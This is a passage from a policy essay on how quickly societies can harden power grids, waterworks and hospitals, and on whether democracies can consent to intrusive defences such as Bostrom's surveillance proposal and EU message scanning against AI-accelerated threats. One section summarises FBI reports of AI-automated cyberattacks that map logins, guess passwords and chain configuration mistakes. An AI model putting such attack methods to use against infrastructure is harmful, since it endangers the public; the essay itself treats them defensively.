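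Stockpiles also need maintenance. The United States used about 85 million protective masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when Covid arrived. Preparedness is easy to cut after years without an emergency, but a well-publicized stockpile might deter an attack. Esvelt argues that people who want to cause mass death can be deterred only if they expect to fail.

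**Cleaner air.** In a room where the air mixes well and ventilation removes most of the virus, the concentration of virus is inversely proportional to the supply of clean air, so raising the supply from two air changes an hour to six cuts the concentration to a third. Aircraft have more than 20 air changes an hour, and Esvelt cites evidence that passengers were considerably safer from Covid there than in other indoor spaces. Bringing ordinary buildings up to that level is expensive and often noisy.

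Far-ultraviolet lamps, which emit light with a wavelength of 200 to 230 nanometers, can kill viruses and bacteria in an occupied room. Unlike ordinary germicidal light, far-ultraviolet light barely penetrates the outer layers of the skin and eyes. A dose of one to two millijoules per square centimeter inactivates about 90 percent of pathogens. An American safety guideline allows 478 millijoules per square centimeter of skin per day. Over eight hours, that is about one millijoule a minute, enough to inactivate 90 percent of airborne pathogens every minute or two. Ventilation would need roughly 70 to 140 air changes an hour to remove them as quickly. Under a stricter international limit of 23 millijoules a day, the same reduction takes 20 to 40 minutes.

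The light works too slowly to protect people who are talking face to face. If a breath takes one second to pass between them, even light at the American limit inactivates only 2 to 4 percent of the pathogens on the way. Brighter lamps could inactivate more if further studies show that higher doses are safe, but strong lamps can also produce ozone, a harmful gas. When Esvelt wrote in 2022, nobody had tested how much the lamps reduce transmission among people.

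Cost was another obstacle. At 2022 prices, lamps cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year for every 100 square meters. American commercial buildings have about nine billion square meters of floor space, so lighting all of it would have cost $0.9 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year. Common infections cost the American economy about $300 billion a year, according to an estimate Esvelt cites. Lighting only the most crowded tenth of the space would have cost $90 billion to $180 billion a year, which could pay for itself if the lamps prevented around half of the losses from these infections. More efficient lamps could change the calculation, and faster research would help develop them.

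If 10,000 installation crews each equipped five areas of 100 square meters per working day, they would finish the most crowded tenth of the country in about nine months and the whole country in seven years.

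## How long it takes to harden power, water and buildings

Fitting every American commercial building with lamps in seven years would be fast compared with most work on power grids, waterworks and hospitals. Their owners keep equipment for decades and normally adopt a safer design only when the old one wears out. Replacing equipment sooner requires money that a regulator or town council must approve, parts that few factories make, and crews who can work without cutting off power or water.

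Cost reviews, permits and maintenance schedules can each delay hardening work. American utilities usually recover the cost of a new wall or transformer through customers' bills, and a state regulator may take about a year to decide whether the expense is justified. Permits can take far longer. The developers of SunZia, a power line between New Mexico and Arizona, applied to cross federal land in 2008 and started building in 2023. Nuclear plants shut down for refueling only every 18 to 24 months, so a repair that needs a shutdown may wait that long even if the parts have arrived.

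The computers that open valves and trip circuit breakers also stay in service much longer than office computers, typically 10 to 15 years compared with 3 to 5, according to the US standards agency NIST. Many run even longer. If a plant replaces one-fifteenth of these computers each year, a safer model that goes on sale today will take seven and a half years to make up half of them.

### Waiting for a transformer

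Transformers raise the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances, and lower it again near the customer. The largest weigh up to 400 tons, and only one American mill makes the special steel for their cores, according to Fortune's *America's grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton machine designed in the 1800s* (2026). Manufacturers build them to order. *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* (Pereira, 2026) puts the average at about 1.3 units per design, so one utility's spare often won't fit another's substation.

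Delivery times for power transformers have more than doubled since 2021. NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a report by a panel that advised the US president, cites average waits of about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024, and mentions an American factory that quoted five years. By the second quarter of 2025 the average was 128 weeks, or 144 for transformers that connect power plants to the grid, according to POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*. Patel (2026) reports in *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion* that even bushings, the insulated fittings that carry current into a transformer, now take two years to arrive.

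Patrick Tarver, a broker who sells transformers from many manufacturers, told POWER Magazine that there is no shortage. Tarver offers delivery within 12 to 14 months after the customer approves the drawings, and blames longer waits on utilities' lists of approved suppliers. Tarver profits when utilities look beyond their usual suppliers, but if the claim is even partly right, a utility that felt threatened could shorten its wait by approving more of them.

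AI is making the wait for grid equipment longer. *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) describes a Johns Hopkins University study by Yury Dvorkin and Boyu Yao, who expect shortages to begin as early as 2027. If demand stays high, they expect the United States to be almost 15 percent short of transformers over the next four years, or about 25 percent short if trade is also disrupted. Data centers could account for up to two-thirds of the equipment shortfall. Dvorkin expects manufacturers to serve the highest bidder first, so a small utility that wants a spare transformer in case of an AI-assisted attack may have to outbid the companies building AI. Several new American factories should help, but the largest won't be ready until 2028.

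### From a shooting to a security plan

On April 16, 2013, someone fired a rifle at the Metcalf substation in California and disabled 17 transformers. Operators avoided a major blackout by rerouting power, but repairs took 27 days. The attack led the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to demand the first mandatory standard for protecting American substations against physical attack. The Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security* gives the dates. NERC is the nonprofit that writes and enforces the grid's reliability standards.

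| Date | Step | Time since the shooting |
|---|---|---|
| March 7, 2014 | FERC orders NERC to write a standard | 11 months |
| May 23, 2014 | NERC submits its proposal | 13 months |
| November 20, 2014 | FERC approves it | 19 months |
| October 1, 2015 | Owners have to start complying | 29 months |
| November 24, 2016 | The last security plans and outside reviews are due | 43 months |
| 2019 | NERC is due to finish its first round of audits | About 6 years |

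Writing the standard took only 77 days. Most of the remaining time went to deciding that the country needed one, reviewing it, and letting owners assess their sites and write plans. The 2016 deadline was for the plans, and construction took longer. Southern California Edison proposed to upgrade eight substations a year through 2020, and Dominion, another large utility, scheduled its spending through 2021.

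The standard covers only the substations whose loss could set off a wider collapse of the grid. ASIS International's *The Power of Physical Security* (2015) estimates that there are 200 or fewer, and SecureIDNews' *New regulations put utilities on the clock for physical security improvements* estimates just under 500. Both figures are less than 1 percent of the country's more than 55,000 transmission substations. Concentrating on these makes sense but leaves local targets exposed. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, left about 45,000 customers without power, some of them for days.

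FERC ordered a review of the standard that same month. According to IESO's *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026), the resulting revision deals with inconsistencies in how owners identify critical sites, and NERC's board adopted it in June 2026 and sent it to FERC in July.

Rules for the grid's computers change no faster. In July 2024 NERC proposed standards that would let utilities use virtualization, in which one physical machine runs several separate virtual ones. FERC approved them in March 2026, and they take effect in April 2028 (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions*, 2026). If AI models keep being released at the 2026 pace, several generations will appear before then.

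### Hospitals and waterworks

After the Northridge earthquake of January 1994 damaged hospitals around Los Angeles, California passed a law giving hospital owners until 2008 to strengthen, replace or close the buildings most likely to collapse, and until 2030 to make sure that their hospitals could keep working after a major earthquake. Legislators repeatedly extended the first deadline, for some hospitals past 2020. In 2024 they gave some small and rural hospitals until 2033 to meet the second. The program will therefore last 36 to 39 years.

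The research organization RAND estimated in 2019 that meeting California's 2030 earthquake standard for hospitals would cost between $34 billion and $143 billion. A hospital also can't send its patients away for two years, so it may have to build a new wing, move a department into it, and only then start on the old one. California chose a distant deadline partly so that owners could replace old buildings when they would have done so anyway. That is reasonable for earthquakes, which are no more likely to strike a weak hospital, but an attacker may choose a hospital because it is weak.

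Most water systems have the additional problem of being small. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, and more than 90 percent serve 10,000 people or fewer. If new controls cost a town with 1,200 households $120,000, each household pays $100. A city with 300,000 households could spend 40 times as much and charge each one $16. The city can also afford a security specialist.

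In March 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to check computer security during their routine inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, arguing that the agency had exceeded its authority, and two water industry associations joined them. A court suspended the rule in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October. Six weeks later, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. American agencies found that the attackers were looking for internet-connected devices with weak or factory-set passwords.

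The rule probably wouldn't have protected Aliquippa in time. States inspect most water systems every three years, so they would have reached only about a quarter of them by that November, though they might have reached nearly all by now. In 2024 the EPA reported that over 70 percent of the systems it had recently inspected were violating basic security requirements in a 2018 law.

### What AI-assisted attackers have done so far

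Newer attacks no longer need a person to try each password. The FBI's December 5 notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), describes AI-driven campaigns that have targeted organizations in several infrastructure sectors since at least October. Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that a Trump administration order tells agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Skinner adds that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, has responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools, including some on infrastructure operators.

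The FBI describes attackers who map login pages, try passwords, misuse cloud accounts and steal data, but it reports no damage to pumps, generators or transformers. The public record therefore still contains nothing close to the worst case in *Superintelligence Strategy*, an AI-enabled cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure.

Access to an office network can be a first step toward reaching the machinery. In 2024 American agencies reported that hackers working for China had kept access to some infrastructure operators' networks for at least five years, apparently to prepare for sabotage in a future conflict. The FBI notes that AI-driven attackers quickly combine small configuration mistakes to gain control of a system. It recommends first fixing the mistakes that could lead attackers to critical systems, which is much faster than replacing the equipment.

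### Two programs that moved fast

In the 1990s many computer programs stored years as two digits and would have confused 2000 with 1900, so programmers had to correct the systems that ran banks, power plants and air traffic control before January 1, 2000. The share of the US government's most important systems that were ready rose from about 27 percent in late 1997 to 99.9 percent by mid-December 1999.

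Nobody could postpone the deadline for fixing the Year 2000 computer bug, and a company that missed it would be among the first to suffer. Money was available too. The US Commerce Department estimated American spending at about $100 billion. In 1998 Congress limited companies' legal risk when they shared information about the bug, so they could warn each other about faulty products. Some organizations had started long before, including the Social Security Administration, which began its repairs in 1989.

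Few serious failures followed the Year 2000 computer repairs. Italy and some other countries prepared much less and also had few, so some of the money was probably wasted. The repairs were easier to speed up than work on a substation because they mainly required programmers and testing, not steel. They also didn't have to stop an attacker, who can try another system after finding one repaired.

Ukraine had to protect its power grid against an enemy that kept adapting. Russia began large-scale missile and drone strikes on the grid in October 2022. Crews surrounded equipment with sandbags and stone-filled wire cages, which stop fragments. From 2023, contractors built concrete shelters around dozens of large transformers to protect against drones. Structures heavy enough to stop missiles cost so much more that Ukraine built few.

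Emergency rules let Ukrainian agencies hire contractors without the usual tenders. Foreign governments donated equipment and gave more than €1 billion to a fund for energy repairs. Engineers also took risks they would have avoided in peacetime. They connected Ukraine to the European grid in March 2022, three weeks after the invasion and about a year ahead of schedule.

The protection was expensive and incomplete. In spring 2024 Russian strikes disabled about nine gigawatts of generating capacity, equal to half the previous winter's peak demand. Concrete can't cover a whole power plant, which is much larger than a transformer. Russian attacks have killed more than 100 energy workers. Skipping tenders also removes a check on corruption, which was already a serious problem. In November 2025 Ukrainian investigators alleged that a group of insiders had demanded kickbacks of 10 to 15 percent from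 the state nuclear company's contractors.

Other countries could provide the same funding and adopt the same emergency rules before an attack, but it is harder to create the same urgency. Programmers knew the exact date of the year 2000 problem, and Ukrainians could see the damage. A utility preparing for a future AI-assisted attack can't show its regulator a date or a ruined substation.

### Fifteen years of work and three years of warning

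Suppose a utility has 150 substations and can harden ten a year. Hardening them all would take 15 years, but a new kind of attack becomes usable in three years. Suppose also that when the substations are ranked by the demand they serve and divided into groups of ten, each group serves 20 percent less demand than the one before.

A utility that starts with its oldest equipment hardens large and small substations in no particular order, so on average it protects another fifteenth of demand each year. If it starts with the most important group, the share protected after t years is:

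(1 − 0.8^t)/(1 − 0.8^15)

| Year | Demand protected, oldest first | Demand protected, most important first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 21% |
| 2 | 13% | 37% |
| 3 (attack becomes usable) | 20% | 51% |
| 4 | 27% | 61% |
| 5 | 33% | 70% |
| 6 | 40% | 76% |
| 7 | 47% | 82% |
| 8 | 53% | 86% |
| 9 | 60% | 90% |
| 10 | 67% | 93% |
| 11 | 73% | 95% |
| 12 | 80% | 97% |
| 13 | 87% | 98% |
| 14 | 93% | 99% |
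| 15 | 100% | 100% |

With the same number of crews, the utility protects 51 percent of demand by the time the attack arrives, compared with 20 percent if it protects substations in order of age. Over the following 12 years, the unprotected shares of demand add up to the equivalent of 2.0 years with no protection, instead of 5.2 years. An attacker who can disable any ten unprotected substations in year 3 can cut off about 11 percent of demand instead of about 20 percent.

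Replacing equipment in order of importance costs more, because the utility throws away equipment that still has years of use left. It also helps only where some sites matter much more than others. If all 150 substations served equal demand, the utility would have protected 20 percent of demand by year 3 whatever order it chose. Small water systems are closer to this case. Each serves few people, so a country can't protect most of their customers by starting with a few systems.

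Hardening substations faster helps whether the utility goes by age or by importance. At 20 substations a year, it would protect 40 percent of demand by year 3 going by age and 76 percent going by importance. The utility could instead keep the original program and add a cheap measure that prevents half of the damage. If that measure reached every substation within two years, the two together would prevent 60 percent of the damage in year 3 going by age and 75 percent going by importance.

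### Manual controls, isolation and spare parts

Manual controls can be such a measure. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine by taking over the grid operators' computers. Workers restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the circuit breakers by hand. In Aliquippa, too, the staff switched to manual operation and the water kept flowing. This works only if the equipment still has manual controls and enough people know how to use them. A small crew can't operate 50 pumping stations by hand at once, and a company that has replaced its night shift with remote monitoring may have to rebuild its ability to run equipment manually.

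Isolating equipment from the internet can also be quick. A utility can disconnect a controller in an afternoon, or install a device that lets readings out but no commands in. Staff then have to drive to the site to change settings they used to change from their desks. Attacks can still reach isolated equipment. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably entered an isolated plant on a USB drive.

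When an attack succeeds, the outage lasts until the damage is repaired. Suppose a town depends on one transformer, and an attack has a 10 percent chance each year of destroying it. If a replacement takes 128 weeks, the town would lose an average of 12.8 weeks of power for each year of risk. A wall that stops four out of five attacks would reduce that average to 2.6 weeks. A spare transformer wouldn't prevent any attacks, but if crews could install it in eight weeks, it would reduce the average loss to 0.8 weeks.

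Crews can take much less than eight weeks if the spare is designed to be moved and installed quickly. In a 2012 test, the US Department of Homeland Security and its partners moved three easily transported transformers from St. Louis to Houston and had them working in less than a week. But a utility that orders a spare today would wait as long as any other buyer, 128 weeks on average. It would then have the spare about six months before the attack in the 15-year example becomes usable.

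Spares also run out if the attacks continue. After the Russian strikes of November 23, 2022, Ukrainian crews cut the number of customers without power from 12 million to 6 million in two days. They had to repair much of the same grid again after later strikes. Donated parts didn't always fit, because much of Ukraine's network runs at 330 or 750 kilovolts, while 400 is common in the rest of Europe.

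Fast recovery is a poor substitute for prevention when the harm happens in the first hours. A spare transformer doesn't help people inside a collapsed hospital or those who have already drunk contaminated water. Fast recovery works well when people can manage without power or water until service returns. Batteries, generators and water tanks give them more time, so a hospital with four days of fuel can keep running through a power cut that takes three days to repair.

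### What AI and robots could shorten

AI could take over much of the paperwork by assessing sites, designing walls, drafting permit applications and preparing the figures that regulators ask for. That alone might save little time. If AI had written NERC's proposal for the substation standard in one day instead of 77, the last security plans would have been due about 41 months after the Metcalf shooting instead of 43. The larger savings would come from faster decisions by FERC, shorter reviews and earlier deadlines for owners.

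Transformers are a more promising case. The average wait was about 50 weeks in 2021 and is 128 weeks today, so at least 78 of those weeks are probably spent in the queue rather than in production. AI-designed factories with robots to wind the coils could shorten both the queue and production, if they can get materials. Dvorkin and Yao expect copper to run short first, followed by steel and nickel, which Tuddenham reports will be nearly impossible to source by 2030. Robots would also have to speed up mines and mills, as in the industrial explosion that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

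Some remedies need little new construction. Dvorkin and Yao recommend cheap sensors that track the load on each transformer, so utilities can use their existing transformers more fully. They also recommend standard designs that let one transformer replace another. AI could help find designs that suit many substations, but utilities would still have to agree on them and accept equipment that fits their own networks a little less well.

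AI can also speed up the response to an attack. The FBI advises organizations to let software revoke stolen passwords and cut off affected systems automatically, with people reviewing afterward. A false alarm in an office might lock out some employees for an hour, but disconnecting the wrong machine in a waterworks or power plant could cause the outage the software is meant to prevent. Operators there will want to test the software for longer.

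Even with abundant robots, crews would have to take equipment out of service to replace it. A grid can spare only a limited number of substations at a time, usually in spring and fall, when demand is low. Utilities could build temporary bypasses to replace more at once, at extra cost. The Congressional Research Service describes how private utilities' spending must clear network studies, internal budgets, regulators and purchasing departments, which together can take years. Publicly owned utilities may need approval from a cooperative's board or city officials. Some of these steps protect customers from paying for walls and spare equipment they don't need, so a regulator who drops them has to decide how much spending to accept for protection against an attack that may never happen.

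## Whether democracies can consent to intrusive defenses in time

Unlike spare transformers and concrete walls, which cost money, some defenses reduce privacy or freedom because they work by watching people or compelling them to act. Voters and legislators have good reasons to deliberate over such measures, even when a new danger leaves little time.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known argument for intrusive defenses comes from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019). Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

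Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball. They require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. Bostrom thinks that if a battery, some metal and a piece of glass had been enough, hundreds of people would each have destroyed a city.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition." In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people,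 or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

Bostrom finds most remedies too weak. Ending research everywhere is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Slowing the most dangerous research gains time, but doesn't solve the problem when no adequate protection exists. Even halving the number of people who want mass destruction might cut the risk they pose by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows whether devastating civilization with a new weapon would take one attacker or thousands, and half as many attackers would often still be enough.

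The two remaining general remedies are preventive policing, which would stop individuals before they act, and global governance, which would stop states. Some dangers call for both. If one person could start a pandemic that kills billions, any country that refused to watch its citizens would endanger all the others.

### A camera around every neck

Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show how far preventive policing might go. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI interprets the recordings as they come in. If it detects something suspicious, an officer looks at the video and can ask the wearer for an explanation or send a drone or the police. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and people monitor the officers.

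Bostrom calculates that watching everyone in the world would take less than 1 percent of global output if it cost $140 per person a year. The total would be about $1.1 trillion a year for the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019. The $140 is a price at which the system would become affordable, not an estimate of what it would cost today. Bostrom adds that the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

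Bostrom doesn't recommend building a mass surveillance system. He considers it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His argument gives one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and he leaves open whether that reason outweighs the ones against. He would start with narrower measures, such as tracking key biological materials and requiring background checks for people who work in certain laboratories.

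In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

### Abuse, tyranny and error

Bostrom lists several dangers himself. Despots could use the system to prevent rebellions, and an intolerant majority could force its views on everyone else. People who knew that everything they did was recorded might stop saying anything unusual. A world government would be a single point of failure, because if a harmful ideology took hold in it, no other country would be left to show a better way. Heavy surveillance might also radicalize people, creating some of the attackers it is supposed to catch.

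The danger of lasting tyranny grows with time. If, for example, the chance that somebody seizes the system and keeps it is 0.5 percent a year, the chance over 50 years is about 22 percent. Bostrom replies that building a careful system in calm times could reduce the risk of tyranny if a frightened government would otherwise build a careless one during a crisis. This is a serious point, but it holds only if the careful system stays careful when the crisis comes.

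False accusations are hard to avoid because attackers are so rare. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction and can't be deterred. At exactly one in a million, the world's eight billion people would include 8,000 such attackers. A system that wrongly accused only one innocent person in 10,000 would accuse 800,000, or 100 for every real attacker. Bostrom expects the public to support jailing innocent people at that rate after the loss of a few great cities, though few voters would support it beforehand.

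The system would also have to miss almost nobody. If it stopped 99 percent of the 8,000, 80 would get through. If a single success is enough to devastate the world, the system would need a 99.991 percent chance of stopping each person to have an even chance of stopping them all. Surveillance of this kind is a weakest-link good, meaning that its protection depends on its weakest point, so a version that voters find tolerable, with exemptions and gaps, might provide little of the protection while still giving up much of the privacy.

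### The missile crisis in 31 hours

Bostrom doubts that voters could wait until a danger is obvious and still act in time. A reliable monitoring system would take many years to build, while a scientific paper and a blog post explaining how to misuse its findings could leave only days or hours to act. Obvious danger doesn't guarantee action either. Both superpowers lived under the threat of nuclear war for decades but achieved only limited disarmament.

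In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse show how haste affects decisions by imagining the 13-day Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 compressed into 31 hours. In this version, President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine whose captain believes war has begun, has less than an hour to talk the captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

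In the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy and his advisers had more than six days between seeing the photographs of the missiles and announcing a naval blockade. Many of them favored an air strike at first. If events had moved ten times faster, they would have had about 15 hours. Kennedy's brother Robert later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks."

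The example shows only that a small group may choose badly when it has to hurry, though better information from AI might make up for some of the lost time. It doesn't involve public consent, because the president consulted about a dozen people in secret and told the country afterward. A legislature that has to hold hearings, consider objections and vote needs far longer.

### The Patriot Act and REAL ID

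Legislatures can move quickly after an attack. Only one senator voted against the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, and President George W. Bush signed it on October 26, 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks.

That same month, the National Security Agency secretly began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk on the president's authority. The records showed who called whom and when, but not what they said. In 2006 a secret court began approving the collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. *USA Today* reported on a huge database of calls that year, but the public got proof only in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked one of the court's orders. Congress voted to end the program in June 2015, and it stopped that November, 14 years after it began.

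In 2014 a government oversight board reported that it could not find any case in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation of a threat to the United States. So Americans gave up some privacy without knowing it and gained little or nothing in safety. A public debate in 2001 might have exposed that weakness, though officials would have objected that it would also have informed terrorists.

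The REAL ID Act of 2005 set national security standards for the driver's licenses that Americans show at airports, with a deadline of 2008. Congress attached it to a bill that funded troops and disaster relief, which few members were willing to oppose, so it passed with little debate. The debate came later, in the states that had to issue the licenses. Around half passed laws or resolutions against the act, objecting to its cost and to the sharing of personal data. Federal officials postponed the deadline repeatedly, most recently because of Covid, and airports began enforcing the rule in May 2025. Even then, travelers without a compliant license could usually fly after extra checks.

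Skipping consent therefore doesn't always save time. Congress avoided an argument in 2005, but the people the defense depended on hadn't agreed to it, and they delayed it by 17 years. Vaccination campaigns face a similar difficulty when people distrust a vaccine that officials approved in a hurry.

### Scanning private messages in Europe

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would have let authorities order messaging services to search for child sexual abuse material, including in end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Critics call the proposal "Chat Control." It forces a choice between privacy and protection similar to the one raised by intrusive defenses against new technologies, though it isn't such a defense itself.

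In 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position that would allow such orders only as a last resort, for a limited time and with a judge's approval. The national governments took until November 26, 2025 to settle theirs, and by then they had dropped the explicit duty to scan, according to a commentary quoted in Tsai (2025), *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*. Negotiations between the two sides began that December.

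EU governments and the European Parliament still disagree, mainly about voluntary scanning by companies. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) describes a leaked German cable from November. At least nine governments want companies to be free to search for known and new images of child sexual abuse, and for adults who approach children for sex. According to the cable, Parliament wants them to search only for known images, only among specific users and only with prior approval.

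Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the EU's message-scanning law, but that is now uncertain. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reported on December 2 that Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, had proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages in the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that companies could then scan messages on people's phones before encrypting them. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, by Breyer (2026), who campaigns against the law, publicizes an open letter in which nearly 600 scientists urge the EU to give up indiscriminate scanning. The two sides are due to meet on December 8 but may not finish then.

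More than four and a half years of argument have changed the proposal a great deal. People who think mass scanning is unlawful can reasonably credit the delay with preventing a mistake, while those who want to find abused children quickly see years of lost evidence. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* cites a Spanish official's report that civil groups had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. More time doesn't settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about both how well the protection works and how much privacy it is worth.

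### An app that people chose to install

The contact-tracing app used in England and Wales during the Covid pandemic shows that a defense can trace contacts without recording who met whom. Phones that came close to each other exchanged random codes over Bluetooth. When a user reported a positive test and agreed to share the result, phones that had stored that user's codes warned their owners. No central database listed anyone's contacts, and nobody had to install the app.

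*The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant et al., 2021) estimates how many cases the app averted from its launch on September 24, 2020, to the end of that year. About 16.5 million people, or 28 percent of the population, used it regularly. One estimate, 284,000 cases (range 108,000 to 450,000), came from combining the number of warnings with the share of warned people who turned out to be infected and assumptions about how well people followed the advice to isolate. The other, 594,000 cases (317,000 to 914,000), came from comparing neighboring areas with different uptake, after adjusting for other differences such as poverty.

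Each additional percentage point of uptake reduced cases by 0.8 percent under the first method and 2.3 percent under the second. The gap suggests real uncertainty. People in areas with high uptake may also have been more careful in other ways, which would inflate the second estimate. A later study, *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, estimated that contact tracing through the app averted one million cases (450,000 to 1.4 million) and 9,600 deaths (4,600 to 13,000) in its first year.

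These are large benefits for a voluntary tool, especially because a warning requires both people to have the app. If 28 percent of people use it, and users and non-users mix at random, it covers 8 percent of contacts (0.28 × 0.28). Doubling uptake to 56 percent would quadruple coverage to 31 percent. Uptake therefore matters even more than it would for a summation good. *Characteristics Influencing Support for the National Health Service COVID-19 App* notes that uptake was lower than expected in many countries, although earlier surveys had found strong support.

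Britain first tested a contact-tracing app that stored contacts centrally, and abandoned it in June 2020, partly because it worked poorly on iPhones. The replacement, which used the private design, arrived about eight months after the country's first COVID-19 cases. A government that had chosen the private design in advance could have launched it sooner.

The app worked because its users wanted to avoid infecting others. Someone building a weapon won't volunteer for monitoring. So the evidence favors voluntary designs for limiting the harm from an attack, such as outbreak warnings, but is little help with finding the attacker beforehand.

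### Too fast for consent, too slow for safety

| Measure | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot Act | Attacks, September 2001 | Signature, October 2001 | 45 days |
| Bulk collection of phone records | Secret start, October 2001 | End, November 2015 | 14 years |
| REAL ID | Law, May 2005 | Enforcement at airports, May 2025 | 20 years |
| EU message scanning | Proposal, May 2022 | No permanent rules by early December 2026 | Over 4.5 years |
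| Contact-tracing app, England and Wales | First British cases, January 2020 | Launch, September 2020 | 8 months |

The fastest measure in this group came after thousands of people had died, and officials took advantage of the mood to do things the public hadn't agreed to. The slower measures left any danger they addressed in place for years. If research ran ten times faster, the EU's four and a half years of negotiation would see as much invention as about 45 years at the old pace.

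Five cases can't establish a general rule, and these are well known because they caused trouble. Legislatures also pass many security measures that nobody disputes. But REAL ID shows that a law can pass without proper debate and still take a long time to be enforced.

### Agreeing on the rules beforehand

Legislators could hold the debate before an emergency, deciding in advance which powers a government may use and what evidence must trigger them. Bostrom considers an extreme version, in which a country builds a full surveillance system and leaves it switched off. He concedes that this creates the means for "turnkey totalitarianism," because whoever controls the switch can turn the system on.

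He suggests reducing that risk through "structured transparency." Several independent parties would have to approve before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. Suppose five parties must approve, and each has a 10 percent chance of going along with an abuse. If they decide independently, the chance that all five go along is one in 100,000. But if one government can appoint all five, that chance may be close to 10 percent. Requiring five approvals also slows down legitimate use. If each party is 95 percent likely to approve a justified request in time, the chance that all five do is only 77 percent.

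Governments don't always use the emergency rules they have prepared. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 allows ministers to make emergency regulations, which lapse within seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days even if it does. When Covid arrived, the government instead relied on older public health law and put a new Coronavirus Act through Parliament in less than a week, both of which gave Parliament less control than the 2004 act.

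Triggers also become less useful when dangers multiply. Suppose a government watches for 20 kinds of attack, each trigger causes a false alarm once in ten years, and each alarm turns on emergency powers for 30 days. The country then spends up to 60 days a year under emergency powers needlessly. If compression raises the number of dangers to 100, false alarms would keep the powers on for up to 300 days a year. Narrow powers for each danger would help, since a false alarm about a virus shouldn't give anyone access to telephone records.

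### Do expiry dates hold?

Legislators often make a hasty law temporary so that they can reconsider it later, with mixed results. Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act an expiry date at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It renewed Section 215 several times, including in 2010 and 2011, while the public and many members of Congress didn't know what the government was using it for. In 2015, after Snowden's disclosures, an approaching expiry date helped force Congress to end the bulk collection of phone records under Section 215. The section's wider powers lapsed in March 2020, when the two chambers failed to agree on a renewal.

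France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and extended it six times. It ended after two years, but only after parliament had moved several of the powers into ordinary law. By contrast, most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act ended within two years. The threat had visibly receded by then, which is less likely to happen when anyone can keep making the weapon.

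The EU has tried temporary rules for message scanning too. Companies need an exemption from European privacy law to scan messages voluntarily. Lawmakers granted one for three years in 2021 and later extended it to April 3, 2026. Governments then wanted two more years without changes, but talks with Parliament failed on March 16, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026). The exemption lapsed despite a warning from the head of Europol, the EU's police agency, about the effect on investigations.

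Almost four months later, on July 23, the governments accepted Parliament's amendments and revived the exemption until April 2028. The new version explicitly excludes end-to-end encrypted messages. The expiry date gave Parliament bargaining power, but it also left a gap in the legal basis for scanning. The three-year exemption is now due to last almost seven years, so the expiry date didn't keep the rules short-lived.

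An expiry date on a government power seems to work best when legislators know how officials have used the power and have to vote to renew it. Faster invention would call for earlier expiry dates, because a two-year law could cover 20 years' worth of new technology. But if a legislature had 40 such laws and reviewed each one every six months, it would hold 80 votes a year, and members would probably approve most renewals with little scrutiny.

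### Watching fewer people

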